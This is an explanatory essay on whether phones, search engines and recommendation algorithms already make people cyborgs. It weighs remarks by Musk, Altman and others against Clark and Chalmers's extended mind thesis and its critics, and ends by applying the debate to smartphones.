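# Are humans already cyborgs? Phones, search engines and recommendation algorithms as parts of the mind

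## What the claim says and who makes it

A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a being that is part living body and part machine. The word dates from 1960 and for decades was used mostly in space medicine and science fiction. More recently, some technologists have applied it to nearly everyone. Many people carry a smartphone, ask Google for facts and scroll through a recommendation feed (a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm chooses and orders, usually by how likely the user is to click, like or keep watching). These technologists argue that such people have already begun to merge with machines, because the devices do part of their remembering, searching and choosing. On this view, a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, would only widen an existing connection.

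The two best-known advocates of the claim have related businesses. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Neither has published anything like a full argument. The claim appears in scattered remarks on stage and in interviews, a blog post by Altman and a 2026 TED talk by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, and the speakers do not all mean the same thing by it.

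### What Musk, Altman and Phoenix said

Musk made the claim on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk explains why we're already cyborgs* (2016), he told his interviewers that everyone has a partial digital version of themselves online, in their emails and social media. Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, a collection of press quotations from the interview, adds his remark that a phone and a computer give their owner "superpowers", more power than the American president had twenty years earlier. Digital Trends reported that at the same event he proposed building an "AI layer", a third layer above the limbic system (older brain structures heavily involved in emotion and drives) and the cortex (the outer part of the brain, which does most of the planning and reasoning).

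At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said people already had a "digital tertiary layer" in their phones, computers and instant answers from Google. He hedged the claim, saying "To some degree we are already a cyborg," according to ScienceAlert. He thought the connection was too slow. Fortune's report of the same speech quotes him saying that the merger is "mostly about bandwidth", the amount of information a link carries per second, and particularly about output, meaning what the person sends to the machine. In 2018 he was still hedging, with "kind of" and "in a weird way". In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that phones, computers and watches "form a tertiary layer on your cognition already", and gave symbiosis with artificial intelligence as Neuralink's long-term aim.

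Musk gives his fullest account in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, where he describes something like a chain of command. The limbic system drives people to seek food or sex, the much cleverer cortex puts its effort into getting them, and the phone and laptop add more computing to the same end. His example is the dating app Tinder. He suggested that in a benign future AI would join the chain, with people as the "source of will". An implant would speed up the slowest link. Musk said the biggest problem with a phone is determining what its owner wants, because the owner can only type and swipe, so an implant would "supersede the cell phone".

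Altman's version is darker. He wrote in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, that the merge had already started and was "a few years in". His evidence is three short assertions: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when"; feeds "determine how we feel"; search engines "decide what we think". He wrote that no single person understands the algorithms behind these any longer, and that he had "a very hard time resisting" them himself. He nevertheless recommends going further, because he expects two species that both want to dominate to come into conflict. He therefore thinks people and superhuman AI should become one team, and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". A merge, for him, could be anything from electrodes in the brain to everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot.

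Phoenix spoke at TED's conference in Vancouver in April 2026. According to an automatic summary of the talk, Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he argued that computers have moved from separate buildings to pockets, wrists and faces, and that each new device has brought the tool closer to the speed of thought. People already leave phone numbers and some judgement calls to their phones, and implants come next. Politico's report on the talk, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), quotes him predicting that people will hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in. He compares the merger to the event about two billion years ago when one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy. This comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks phones have already merged with their owners,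 because the cell and the mitochondrion can no longer live without each other, while a phone works just as well for the next person who picks it up. Phoenix may see this, since he puts humanity "on the cusp" of the merger, whereas Altman said nine years earlier that it was already under way.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil summed up the idea in September 2026, when he joined Subsense, a startup that wants to connect brains to computers with nanoparticles that the user snorts. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said (Fortune, 2026).

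### Three claims under one name

At least three different claims are at work in these statements:

- The extension claim: phones, search engines or algorithms are already parts of their users' minds.
- The degree claim: a phone and a brain implant differ only in degree, chiefly in bandwidth.
- The control claim: algorithms already steer what people feel, think and do, so that the merger is going badly.

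Musk makes the first two claims. Altman makes the third, and seems to treat it as proof of the first. Phoenix and Kurzweil rely mostly on the second.

A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Somebody might accept the extension claim, that a phone full of notes is part of its owner's mind, but reject the degree claim because they think opening the skull and reading signals straight from neurons is a different kind of thing from typing. Somebody else might accept the degree claim but not the extension claim, and think that the phone is a tool, the implant would be a faster tool, and neither is part of anyone. The control claim doesn't depend on the extension claim either, since a state broadcaster can steer what a country thinks without becoming part of any viewer's mind.

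The extension and control claims are also in tension, though they don't quite contradict each other. Musk and Altman are talking about the same phones, but they describe influence running in opposite directions. In Musk's account, a wish starts in the limbic system and travels outward to the device, which serves it, whereas in Altman's the device is the source and the person complies. "Our phones control us" implies two parties, and if the phone were simply part of the person, it would be hard to say who the second party was. People do speak of fighting their own cravings, which are certainly parts of them, and Altman's confession about resisting the algorithms reads a lot like that. But this defense requires explaining why a feed is more like a craving than a persistent salesman, which Altman doesn't try to do.

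Musk also worries about control. In the Axios interview, he warned that AI could watch how people react online and adjust propaganda within milliseconds. He did not connect this with the tertiary layer, although much of the propaganda would reach people through their phones, which are part of that layer.

Musk himself complicates the claim that the difference is one of degree. When Fridman asked whether human experience itself would change at some data rate, Musk said yes. He later added that with a very high bit rate, "We would be something different", a "futuristic cyborg", perhaps in ten or fifteen years. A difference of degree can be big enough to have that effect, but then most of what people would find striking about the merger is still to come, and saying that we are "already" cyborgs overstates what has happened so far.

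### The argument in steps

Put together as charitably as the statements allow, the argument runs like this:

1. People routinely rely on phones, search engines and algorithms to remember, to find things out and to decide.
2. Whatever a person relies on in that way is part of that person's mind.
3. So phones, search engines and algorithms are already parts of their users' minds. (The extension claim, from 1 and 2.)
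4. A phone and a brain implant differ only in degree, chiefly in bandwidth. (The degree claim.)
5. So the merger of people and machines has already begun, and an implant would only carry it further. (From 3 and 4.)

Altman's version has two more steps, which together make up the control claim:

6. Algorithms already steer what people feel, think and do.
7. So the merger is going badly. (From 5 and 6.)

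Hardly anyone disputes that people rely on their devices (premise 1), though surveys and memory experiments are needed to establish how much and for what. Whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on premise 2, the step from reliance to being part of a mind. Even proof that every adult on Earth consults a phone two hundred times a day would not support that step, because it concerns what a mind is. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have defended a similar but more careful claim, the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind if they meet certain conditions.

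To test the degree claim (premise 4), researchers can measure how fast information passes between a person and a device to find out how large the bandwidth gap is. Showing that bandwidth is the only difference that matters requires other evidence, such as what happens to people when somebody takes the device away. The steering in premise 6 is the easiest part to test, since researchers can alter people's feeds, or switch them off, and see whether mood and opinion change.

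The claim that phones and implants differ only in degree also supports the conclusion less than its proponents suppose. If the phone is part of the mind, the implant will be too. But if the phone is only a tool, then by the same reasoning the implant is only a very good tool, and using it doesn't merge anyone with a machine. So the degree claim can't show whether either one is part of the mind.

### What "cyborg" has meant

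Some of the argument's appeal comes from the word "cyborg". The astronautics researcher Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline coined it for their proposal to alter astronauts' bodies to suit space instead of surrounding them with an artificial Earth environment. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) reserved the term for a person plus added devices that work together "unconsciously" as one self-regulating system. Their model was homeostasis, the way a body holds its temperature or blood pressure steady without conscious attention. In one of their examples, a sensor measures blood pressure, the system compares it with a target suited to conditions in space, and the difference determines how much of a drug an implanted pump releases. Such pumps already existed, and the paper includes a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin.

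A phone falls far short of this definition, because it regulates nothing in the body and works mainly by getting its owner's attention. Clynes and Kline wanted to spare the astronaut that demand on his attention. A man who must keep checking on his equipment to stay alive, they wrote, "becomes a slave to the machine", and the point of the cyborg was to leave him free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Altman's complaint that phones tell people what to do describes something close to the condition that the first cyborg was supposed to prevent.

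The meaning of "cyborg" then widened. The encyclopedia entry *Cyborgs* traces the word into films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, and names Donna Haraway's 1985 essay, *A Cyborg Manifesto*, as its main intellectual influence. Haraway wrote that by the late twentieth century everyone was a hybrid of machine and organism: "in short, we are cyborgs". Musk's claim thirty years later sounds similar, but Haraway calls the cyborg a fiction that maps social and bodily reality, and offers it as a resource for the political imagination rather than as a finding about what gadgets do to minds.

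Amber Case, who studies people's dealings with technology as a "cyborg anthropologist", applied the word to phones in a 2010 TED talk, *We are all cyborgs now*. Case told the audience that they were cyborgs every time they looked at a screen, and cited the 1960 paper to define a cyborg as an organism with added outside components "for the purpose of adapting to new environments". The original sentence also requires the components to extend the organism's self-regulatory control, and without that condition a person wearing a coat would count as a cyborg. Case argued that older tools extended the physical self, while computers extend "the mental self", which is why losing data can feel like a loss in one's own mind. Case worried that people no longer take time to reflect, but denied that machines were taking over, and so held the extension claim while rejecting most of what Altman would later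 say. A reply in HuffPost, by a writer whose organisation sold half-cockroach, half-machine "living cyborgs" to schools, accepted that people with advanced medical devices are cyborgs and asked whether a "symbiotic fusion of human and machine" really describes everyone else.

"Cyborg" can now mean a person who depends on tools, a person who has a machine as a working part of the body, or a person whose mind includes tools. Nearly everyone is a cyborg in the first sense, and nearly everyone always has been. Some people are cyborgs in the second sense, such as those with pacemakers, but having a phone doesn't make someone one. The claim that humans are already cyborgs is both surprising and open to dispute only in the third sense.

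Musk needs the mental sense, since a "layer on your cognition" has to be more than a handy gadget. But the facts he offers (apps, email, quick answers from Google) establish only dependence, and what Neuralink makes fits the bodily sense. He switches between the three senses without distinguishing them. Phoenix moves from dependence now to implants later, and doesn't need the mental sense as long as he claims only that merger is near. Kurzweil needs only the bodily sense. Altman's example of being steered by a feed requires only dependence, and his example of friendship with a chatbot arguably requires even less. But he wants a merge so that people and AI stop being rivals, which requires some real union of interests, and dependence on a phone doesn't create one.

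### Hudson's and Torres's replies

Alex Hudson replied to Altman on a personal blog on 7 December 2017, agreeing that technology was accelerating but denying that any merge had begun. Altman had written that feeds "determine" how people feel and that search engines "decide" what they think. Hudson restates this more weakly, saying that feeds "influence" feelings and dropping the word "decide" for search engines. Hudson then argues that influence is not merger, and that television and the press have had plenty of influence too. The weaker wording is a little unfair to Altman, but it matters less than one might expect, because even full control would not be merger, just as a jailer who decides nearly everything about a prisoner's day is still a separate person from the prisoner.

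Hudson's better point is that using technology, or deferring to it, is no sign of a merge. People measure rooms with lasers and trust calculators for sums they could not do by hand, and if tool use were enough, then the merge "has already started in crows". This counts against premise 2, because if reliance alone made something part of a mind, far too much would qualify. The objection would not apply to a defender who required more than reliance, but neither Musk nor Altman does. The signs of a merge that Hudson would accept are less convincing. They include machines that discover new materials, improve their own software and design manufacturing methods without human involvement. All of that could happen without anyone being more closely joined to a machine than before, and it looks more like machines becoming independent of people.

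The philosopher Émile Torres criticised Altman twice in 2026, changing position between the two criticisms. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, from the spring, Torres wrote that becoming best friends with an AI does not sound like "a true merge", and that Altman really means people turning into digital beings. Altman had told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. The word "merge" describes little if it covers both befriending a chatbot and giving up the biological body.

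In July, Torres (2026) conceded much more in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Torres wrote that humans have in a sense been merging with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools, and that one could call those ancestors rudimentary cyborgs. For Torres, the important distinction is between technologies that improve human beings as human beings and technologies meant to replace them with something else. Torres therefore objects to where Altman wants to go, but now agrees with him that the process has started. Torres also counts AI companionship among the signs, though in the spring it had not counted as a true merge.

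Torres's main example is students who hand their critical thinking to AI. Torres argues that they are making AI part of their cognitive systems, alongside the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, so that suddenly losing it might feel like a "serious if reversible form of brain damage". The evidence for this is weak. Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of anyone in it who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands, but a few well-known offenders could explain that result. Even if the habit is common, a student who submits a machine's essay has avoided thinking about the subject, and it is strange to call that thinking with a larger mind. The comparison with brain damage is more useful because it suggests looking at what people can no longer do without the device. But a commuter may also be helpless when their car breaks down, and no one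 considers the car part of the commuter's mind.

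## A notebook as part of a mind: the philosophical argument

Counting the phone as part of a mind but not the commuter's car requires a narrower test than reliance. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers one. A note to the paper lists the two philosophers "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first. The paper begins with a computer game, to show that thinking can happen partly outside the head, and then uses a notebook to show that a person can keep a belief there.

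### Three ways to turn a shape

In the game Tetris, shapes fall down a screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps at the bottom. Clark and Chalmers imagine three people judging whether a shape will fit. The first turns the shape in their head. The second can also press a button that turns it on the screen. The third lives in "the cyberpunk future" and has a neural implant that turns the image as fast as the button does.

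Using the implant looks like thinking, just as turning the shape in imagination does. Yet the implant does the same computing as the button, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the button is outside. Treating that difference as decisive would assume that thinking stops at the skull, which is the very point in question. Clark and Chalmers conclude that pressing the button is part of the player's thinking too. They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle: a process done outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

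The first two cases are real. According to a 1994 calculation by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, which Clark and Chalmers cite, turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in imagination and about 300 with the button (200 to select the button and 100 to turn the shape). Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to get it into position. They called this an "epistemic action", one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. By contrast, someone who puts cement into a hole in a dam does so just to fill the hole.

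These results explain why players use the button, but they would be just as true if the button were only a tool. A tape measure also saves a carpenter time and mental effort. To show that the button is part of the player's mind, the argument also needs the parity principle, which depends on a judgement about what people would call thinking if it happened in the head. The principle doesn't explain what makes something thinking.

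The example also supports the degree claim less than it seems to. The button and the implant count as alike in it, as Musk would want, but bandwidth has little to do with the similarity. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark wrote that the most important difference between the players is whether they can take the resource with them. The button works only where there is a game console, while the implant goes wherever its owner goes.

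### Inga, Otto and the museum

Someone could accept the argument about turning shapes and still hold that beliefs stay in the brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Most people would say that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, as everyone believes thousands of things they aren't currently thinking about. Philosophers call these dispositional or standing beliefs.

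Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that before he looked up the address, Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street, as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what a person does, and writing on a page can have that role.

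Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the difference between the two men's beliefs must lie in their notebooks. This argument will persuade only those who already accept that Otto believes the address before he looks it up. A critic can say that, until the two men open their notebooks, they hold the same belief, that the address is written down.

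That reply is the most common response to the case, and Clark calls it the "Otto 2-step". On this account, Otto at first believes only that the notebook contains the address, then reads it and forms a new belief about the street. Clark answers that one could equally say Inga believes that her memory contains the address, consults it and forms a new belief. Nobody describes her this way, because she has no beliefs about her memory when she sets out for a museum. She just uses it, and Otto uses his notebook with as little thought.

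The answer works for Otto as Clark and Chalmers describe him, but their example is a convenient one. His illness makes him forget addresses without disrupting his habits of writing them down and looking them up. Someone who stops to wonder whether they wrote the address down, or which pocket the notebook is in, does have beliefs about the notebook, so the two-step description is accurate for that person.

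Clark and Chalmers limit their claim in two ways. First, they allow that conscious experience may stay in the head. A critic could therefore restrict the mind to what is conscious, but this would exclude almost everything Inga knows at any given moment, as well as the notebook. Second, they decline to argue about what "belief" ordinarily means. They say people ought to use the word so that it covers Otto's case, because the wider notion is more useful in explanation. Their thesis is therefore partly a proposal to change a concept, which is worth accepting only if the changed concept explains more.

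### The trust and glue conditions

People often act on information they didn't already believe, such as a road sign or a stranger's directions. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that set his notebook apart from such information. Later writers call the first three the trust and glue conditions. The fourth is past endorsement.

1. The resource is reliably available, and the person routinely uses it. Otto rarely acts on such matters without checking his notebook. Without this condition, a tourist who opened a guidebook once would count as already believing what was in it.
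2. The person can get at the information easily. A belief has to be there to guide action when the occasion comes up, and information that somebody could recover only after a struggle, or with a psychotherapist's help, begins to look like something else. A slow link between memory and the rest of the mind would not matter in itself.
3. The person believes the information automatically. Otto doesn't check what he reads against other sources. Clark contrasts this with other people's opinions, which listeners usually weigh before accepting.
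4. The person consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason. This keeps out, for instance, a page that somebody has in front of them and has not yet read.

Clark and Chalmers immediately question whether past endorsement is necessary. People may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them, perhaps through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and it seems arbitrary to hold a notebook to a stricter standard than a brain. Clark's later list includes only the first three conditions.

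None of the conditions has to be met perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps or has had too much to drink. The conditions don't give a sharp boundary either. Clark and Chalmers say that if the owner of a personal organiser often answers questions with "I don't know" instead of checking it, its contents count less clearly as beliefs. They say another person might even play the notebook's part, and give the example of the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him.

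Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" unless the user is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, though certain files on a person's own computer may qualify. They were writing in 1998, so phones, web search and AI assistants each need to be checked against the conditions again. But their view of the Internet shows how far the extended mind thesis is from Musk and Altman's premise that reliance is enough. Musk's evidence included instant answers from Google. Clark, writing when people could already search from a phone, said that mobile access to Google would fail the conditions because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

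### Natural-born cyborgs

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark argues that human brains are built to take in tools, so people can be cyborgs without implants. On his account, spoken language, writing and pen-and-paper arithmetic had made people cyborgs long before anyone owned a computer.

Clark and Chalmers had already compared people to fish, which swim so efficiently partly because they use swirls in the water, including some they make by flapping their tails. In the same way, a child's brain grows up surrounded by words and symbols and develops to rely on them, never learning to do the whole job alone because it never has to.

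In the book, Clark also argues against the idea that each person has an inner boss who makes the real decisions and merely uses everything else. The philosopher Keith Butler had relied on this idea when he objected to the extended mind thesis, saying that the brain always has the final say over the notebook. Clark replies that the same test would exclude parts of the brain from the mind. If only the frontal lobes have the final say, then Inga's memory of the museum isn't part of her mind either, since stored memories don't make decisions. The reply is a good one, and it also raises a problem for Musk's picture of people as the "source of will".

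The book may not support the claim that merger has begun. If humans have been cyborgs since they learned to talk, then the phone did not start the merger, and Altman's "a few years in" is wrong by many thousands of years. The biology is also what one would expect if tools were only tools, since a hand can be well shaped for gripping a stone without the stone being part of the hand.

### The mathematician's pencil

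Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the thesis's most persistent critics, put their complaint as a joke in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and give what they take to be Clark's answer: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call the error the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer from a close connection between two things that one is part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

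In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that a part of a thinking system need not think by itself. He asked why a neuron in a monkey's visual system thought that there was a spiral in front of it. "Because it was coupled to the monkey" is an equally silly answer, yet the neuron is certainly part of the system with which the monkey thinks. Clark added that he and Chalmers never said that any connection would do, and that they drew up their conditions to specify which connections would.

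The example of the monkey's neuron answers the joke by showing that something that can't think may be part of something that can, but the charge isn't fully answered until we know which unthinking things are parts. The trust and glue conditions describe a very close working relationship, and a critic can accept this and still ask why closeness makes something part of a mind.

Adams and Aizawa look for a "mark of the cognitive", a feature of mental processes themselves that separates them from other processes, but admit that psychology has no settled theory of one. Their own proposal begins with meaning. Ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on what the letters stand for, while a brain state that represents a tree doesn't depend on such an agreement for its meaning. They call the brain's kind of meaning "non-derived content" and hold that a process without any of it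 is not mental.

Clark replies by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages, which they can call up and read later. The words on those pages mean what they do by convention, but surely, he argues, everyone would count the store as part of the Martians' memory. He adds that whenever Otto reads his notebook, his brain is full of states that have meaning of their own, so the process as a whole meets Adams and Aizawa's condition. They would say that the process in the notebook doesn't meet it. Whether Otto meets the condition therefore depends on whether the relevant process includes both his brain and his notebook, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

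The other half of their proposal concerns how the processing works. Adams and Aizawa argue that the brain follows principles of its own, and that tools follow so many different ones that no single science could cover both. Clark answers that the brain's workings may be just as mixed, since conscious sight and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand seem to rely on quite different mechanisms. As evidence that gadgets process information differently from brains, Adams and Aizawa say that computers and cell phones cannot handle language or recognise faces across varied conditions. Ordinary phones can now do both. They may still do so differently from brains, but critics would need other evidence to show it.

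Greif (2015), in *What is the extension of the extended mind?*, tries to answer the coupling objection with evolutionary history. On his account, an outside thing belongs to a mental function only if relying on it has helped to sustain that function over generations. He compares this to spiders' webs. A spider may lose its web repeatedly, but webs are still part of the reason spiders can make them. This account gives a principled way to exclude accidental connections. It gives less support for counting a new phone as part of the mind, and Greif thinks the basic cases are features of the natural environment, not artefacts.

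### Rupert's cheaper explanation

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts nearly all the facts about how heavily people rely on their surroundings. He denies that these facts require anything more than scaffolding, which is outside support that helps thinking without being part of the mind. Philosophers usually call this view embedded cognition. Wheeler illustrates the difference with someone who does a jigsaw puzzle by moving the pieces around. On both views, moving the pieces helps, but only on the extended view are the pieces part of the thinking in the same sense as the neurons.

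According to Rupert, people slide from seeing the surroundings as scaffolding for thinking to seeing them as part of it, because it is often impossible to understand thinking without studying the surroundings. But nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, and that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if scaffolding explains the facts equally well, people should prefer it, because it changes less of what they already have reason to believe.

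He then argues that it explains some facts better. In one kind of memory experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as those of married couples. The experimenters then announce that everyone has divorced and remarried, and ask people to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list because their memories of the old pairs interfere. In another experiment, by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people had to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence to connect the words remembered them better than those who read one supplied by the experimenters.

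Someone who used a notebook would show neither effect. They would copy out the new couples and read off the right answers the first time, and it would not matter who had written the sentence about the cow. Rupert did not run these notebook versions, but there is little doubt how they would turn out. He concludes that a notebook isn't memory in the sense that psychologists study. A definition of "memory" broad enough to include notebooks would also imply that a man who lived in a library in some sense knew everything in its books, though we can account for everything he does by saying that he can look things up.

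Several critics point out such differences. Clark replies that he claims only that what a notebook stores guides reasoning and action in the same way as what a brain stores, once somebody retrieves it. He never claimed that the two work alike in detail. A psychologist might be able to plant a false memory of a car's colour in Otto's brain but not in his notebook, yet in either case Otto will answer questions from whatever he retrieves. If we insisted on an exact match, we would have to deny that an alien had beliefs just because its recall was slightly faster than ours, or less prone to error.

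Clark is right that someone can have beliefs without getting divorced couples mixed up. But Rupert can agree, because he is asking what a science of the mind would gain from such a broad category. Clark and Chalmers had answered that it would gain simplicity, since mentioning the notebook in every explanation of what Otto does is "one step too many". That is fair for explaining why Otto walks to 53rd Street, but an explanation of why he masters a new list of couples at once while Inga needs practice has to mention the notebook. The experiments make scaffolding the safer description and give no reason to prefer the more radical one. They don't refute the radical description either, since a preference for smaller changes is only a reason to hold off on accepting it.

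### Tools that do not resemble the brain

Some defenders of the extended mind thesis responded by no longer looking for similarities between tools and the brain. Richard Menary and John Sutton argue that tools become part of thinking because they complement the brain by supplying what it lacks. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a separate approach from one based on similar roles, and *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* (Piredda and Di Francesco, 2020) calls it the second wave of the theory. In long multiplication, for example, the brain handles the small sums, while the paper, which can't add, keeps a record of the dozen figures that the brain is bad at holding. A person who has learned to use the two together can do sums that neither could do alone.

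On this view, Rupert's experiments don't count against treating a notebook as part of a mind. If the notebook worked just like Otto's memory, it would be useless to him. It is worth carrying because last month's entries don't interfere with today's.

But a well-designed aid also complements the brain, so a believer in embedded cognition would expect the same division of labour. The parity principle at least provided a rough test, which was to imagine the process inside the head and ask whether we would call it part of the mind. Without that test, defenders of the extended mind thesis need another way to tell a part of the mind from a well-designed aid. Menary and Sutton have removed an objection to the thesis without adding much evidence for it.

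### Would the mind swallow the encyclopedia?

Many critics worry that if Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, far too many other things will count as well, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. Rupert's example is directory enquiries, the telephone service that gives out people's numbers. Otto can always call it, he gets an answer easily, and he automatically believes what the operator tells him. This meets all three trust and glue conditions, so he seems to already believe the correct phone number of every listed person in the country, which is absurd.

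Requiring past endorsement would solve this, since Otto has never consciously accepted most of those numbers. But Rupert argues that the requirement also undermines the thesis. Conscious acceptance happens in the head, so if nothing can become a belief without it, the head is special after all, and saying that Otto uses his notebook is more natural than saying it is part of him. Requiring only that Otto made the record himself would not help either, because a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke without knowing anything in it.

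Clark replies that the three conditions give sensible results if applied strictly. Otto's notebook and the Tetris implant pass, while a book in Clark's home library fails and other people usually fail. An encyclopedia on the shelf would presumably fail too. But a pocket encyclopedia that someone carries everywhere, consults constantly and never questions meets all three conditions, so its owner apparently believes every article in it, read or unread. Requiring past endorsement would exclude even the articles the owner has read and accepted, because they are not in the book as a result of that acceptance, whereas Otto's notes are in his notebook because he put them there.

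Piredda and Di Francesco quote Clark as writing in later work that past endorsement "looks too strong", but that dropping it "opens the floodgates" to an explosion of supposed beliefs. As far as they know, neither Clark nor Chalmers has fully worked out the problem. They suggest rejecting past endorsement but keeping its link with consciousness. People normally have direct access to their thoughts and act on them without asking whose they are, and Piredda and Di Francesco want to base a test for what is mental on that kind of access.

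They also note that Clark sometimes describes thinking as "organism-centered" even though it isn't "organism-bound". This partly accepts Rupert's point that the person inside the skin has a special place. It also makes "merger" a poor word, since a notebook joining a mind centred on Otto is more like an addition to Otto than a union of two things.

### Possible minds and actual ones

The two sides are closer than they seem on whether thinking actually extends beyond the brain. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, grant that it could and deny only that anyone has shown that it does. Clark says in his reply that he and Chalmers never claimed such extension was common, only that it would occur in "fairly easily imaginable circumstances", which leaves open whether it occurs at all and how widely. So neither side, in that exchange, claims as Musk does that everyone with a phone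 and a computer is already a cyborg. Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* comes much closer to that claim. It is consistent with his reply only if humans can be naturally suited to making tools part of themselves while few of them keep any beliefs outside their heads.

Philosophers still disagree about how closely a written note must resemble an ordinary belief to count as part of the mind. Clark says it is enough if the person typically trusts the information and it guides their choices in roughly the usual way. He concedes that what people store outside the body probably never has quite the same role as what they store in the brain, and says he doesn't see how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ. Adams and Aizawa were still defending the opposing view in 2010. Miłkowski and colleagues consider the yes-or-no dispute outdated, and would rather researchers explain particular abilities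 by whatever mix of brain, body and equipment produces them. Psychologists can probably work on those terms, but anyone who claims that humans are already cyborgs can't set the dispute aside, because that is a yes-or-no claim.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised an objection that applies more to modern devices than to Otto's notebook. He argued that notebooks sit in a shared and often contested space, where other people can get at them. Signals inside the body come from parts that have evolved to cooperate, while information that arrives through the senses may come from someone with an interest in deceiving. Clark replied that what matters is how much people actually guard against deception in normal life. On his view, Otto's notebook works like memory as long as he never worries that someone is forging entries, but it stops being part of his mind if he becomes suspicious and starts to double-check.

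Whether the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind then depends on his confidence in it, justified or not. A forger who added entries without Otto suspecting would be adding directly to his beliefs. This is unlikely with a paper notebook, because ordinarily only Otto writes in it.

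## The smartphone: contacts, maps and constant presence

Chalmers moved the argument from the notebook to the phone in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He had bought an iPhone a month earlier and wrote that it had already taken over some of the central functions of his brain. It stored phone numbers and addresses that he would once have memorised, and he used it to work out tips, plan the coming months and look up his favourite dishes when he ordered at a local restaurant. Friends joked that he should have it implanted. Chalmers replied that if Clark was right, "all this would do is speed up the processing and free up my hands", because the iPhone was already part of his mind.

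That combines the extension claim and the degree claim, more than eight years before Musk's appearance at the Code Conference. Chalmers also made the extension claim in a TEDx talk in Sydney, where he called the iPhone's memory "basically my memory", according to a transcript in The Singju Post.

The rest of the foreword is more cautious. Chalmers thinks that an opponent's best hope is to draw the edge of the mind at perception and action. Otto has to look at his notebook and reach for it, and a phone's owner has to look and tap, but Inga can remember an address without doing anything similar. The natural explanation for why Otto reached for the notebook is the one in the "Otto 2-step", that he believed only that the notebook contained the address. But it is just as natural to say that Otto walked north because he believed the museum was there. Chalmers accepts both explanations. He compares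 the case to a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and says that whether Otto's belief extends into the notebook can depend on what we want to explain.

This is a large concession for anyone who wants to use the iPhone as evidence for a yes-or-no claim that merger has begun.

Chalmers also doubts that anything like Otto's notebook extends consciousness. He suggests that consciousness may need direct access to information at extremely high bandwidth, which some future device might provide. If so, an implant could do more than speed up the processing and free his hands.

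### Contacts, notes and directions

Chalmers wrote that "parts of" his iPhone had become parts of him, but didn't say how to tell which parts. The trust and glue conditions give different results for stored contacts, the owner's notes and turn-by-turn directions.

The phone as a whole easily meets the condition of being reliably available and routinely used. Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Drain*, cite surveys in which owners used their phones about 85 times a day and 91 per cent said they never left home without them. But those 85 uses cover everything a phone does, and somebody could pick it up that often to read messages without opening the notes app for months. Contacts meet the condition more easily than notes, since most people go through them whenever they make a call. Some drivers turn on directions for every trip and others only in an unfamiliar town.

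Some information on a phone is also easier to reach than the rest. A contact appears after a few letters, and a navigation app announces the next turn without the driver having to ask, but a note is easy to find only if its owner remembers writing it. Someone might save the code for a friend's gate, forget about it and text the friend to ask for it again. The code is on their phone, but it is no more available to them than if they had never written it down.

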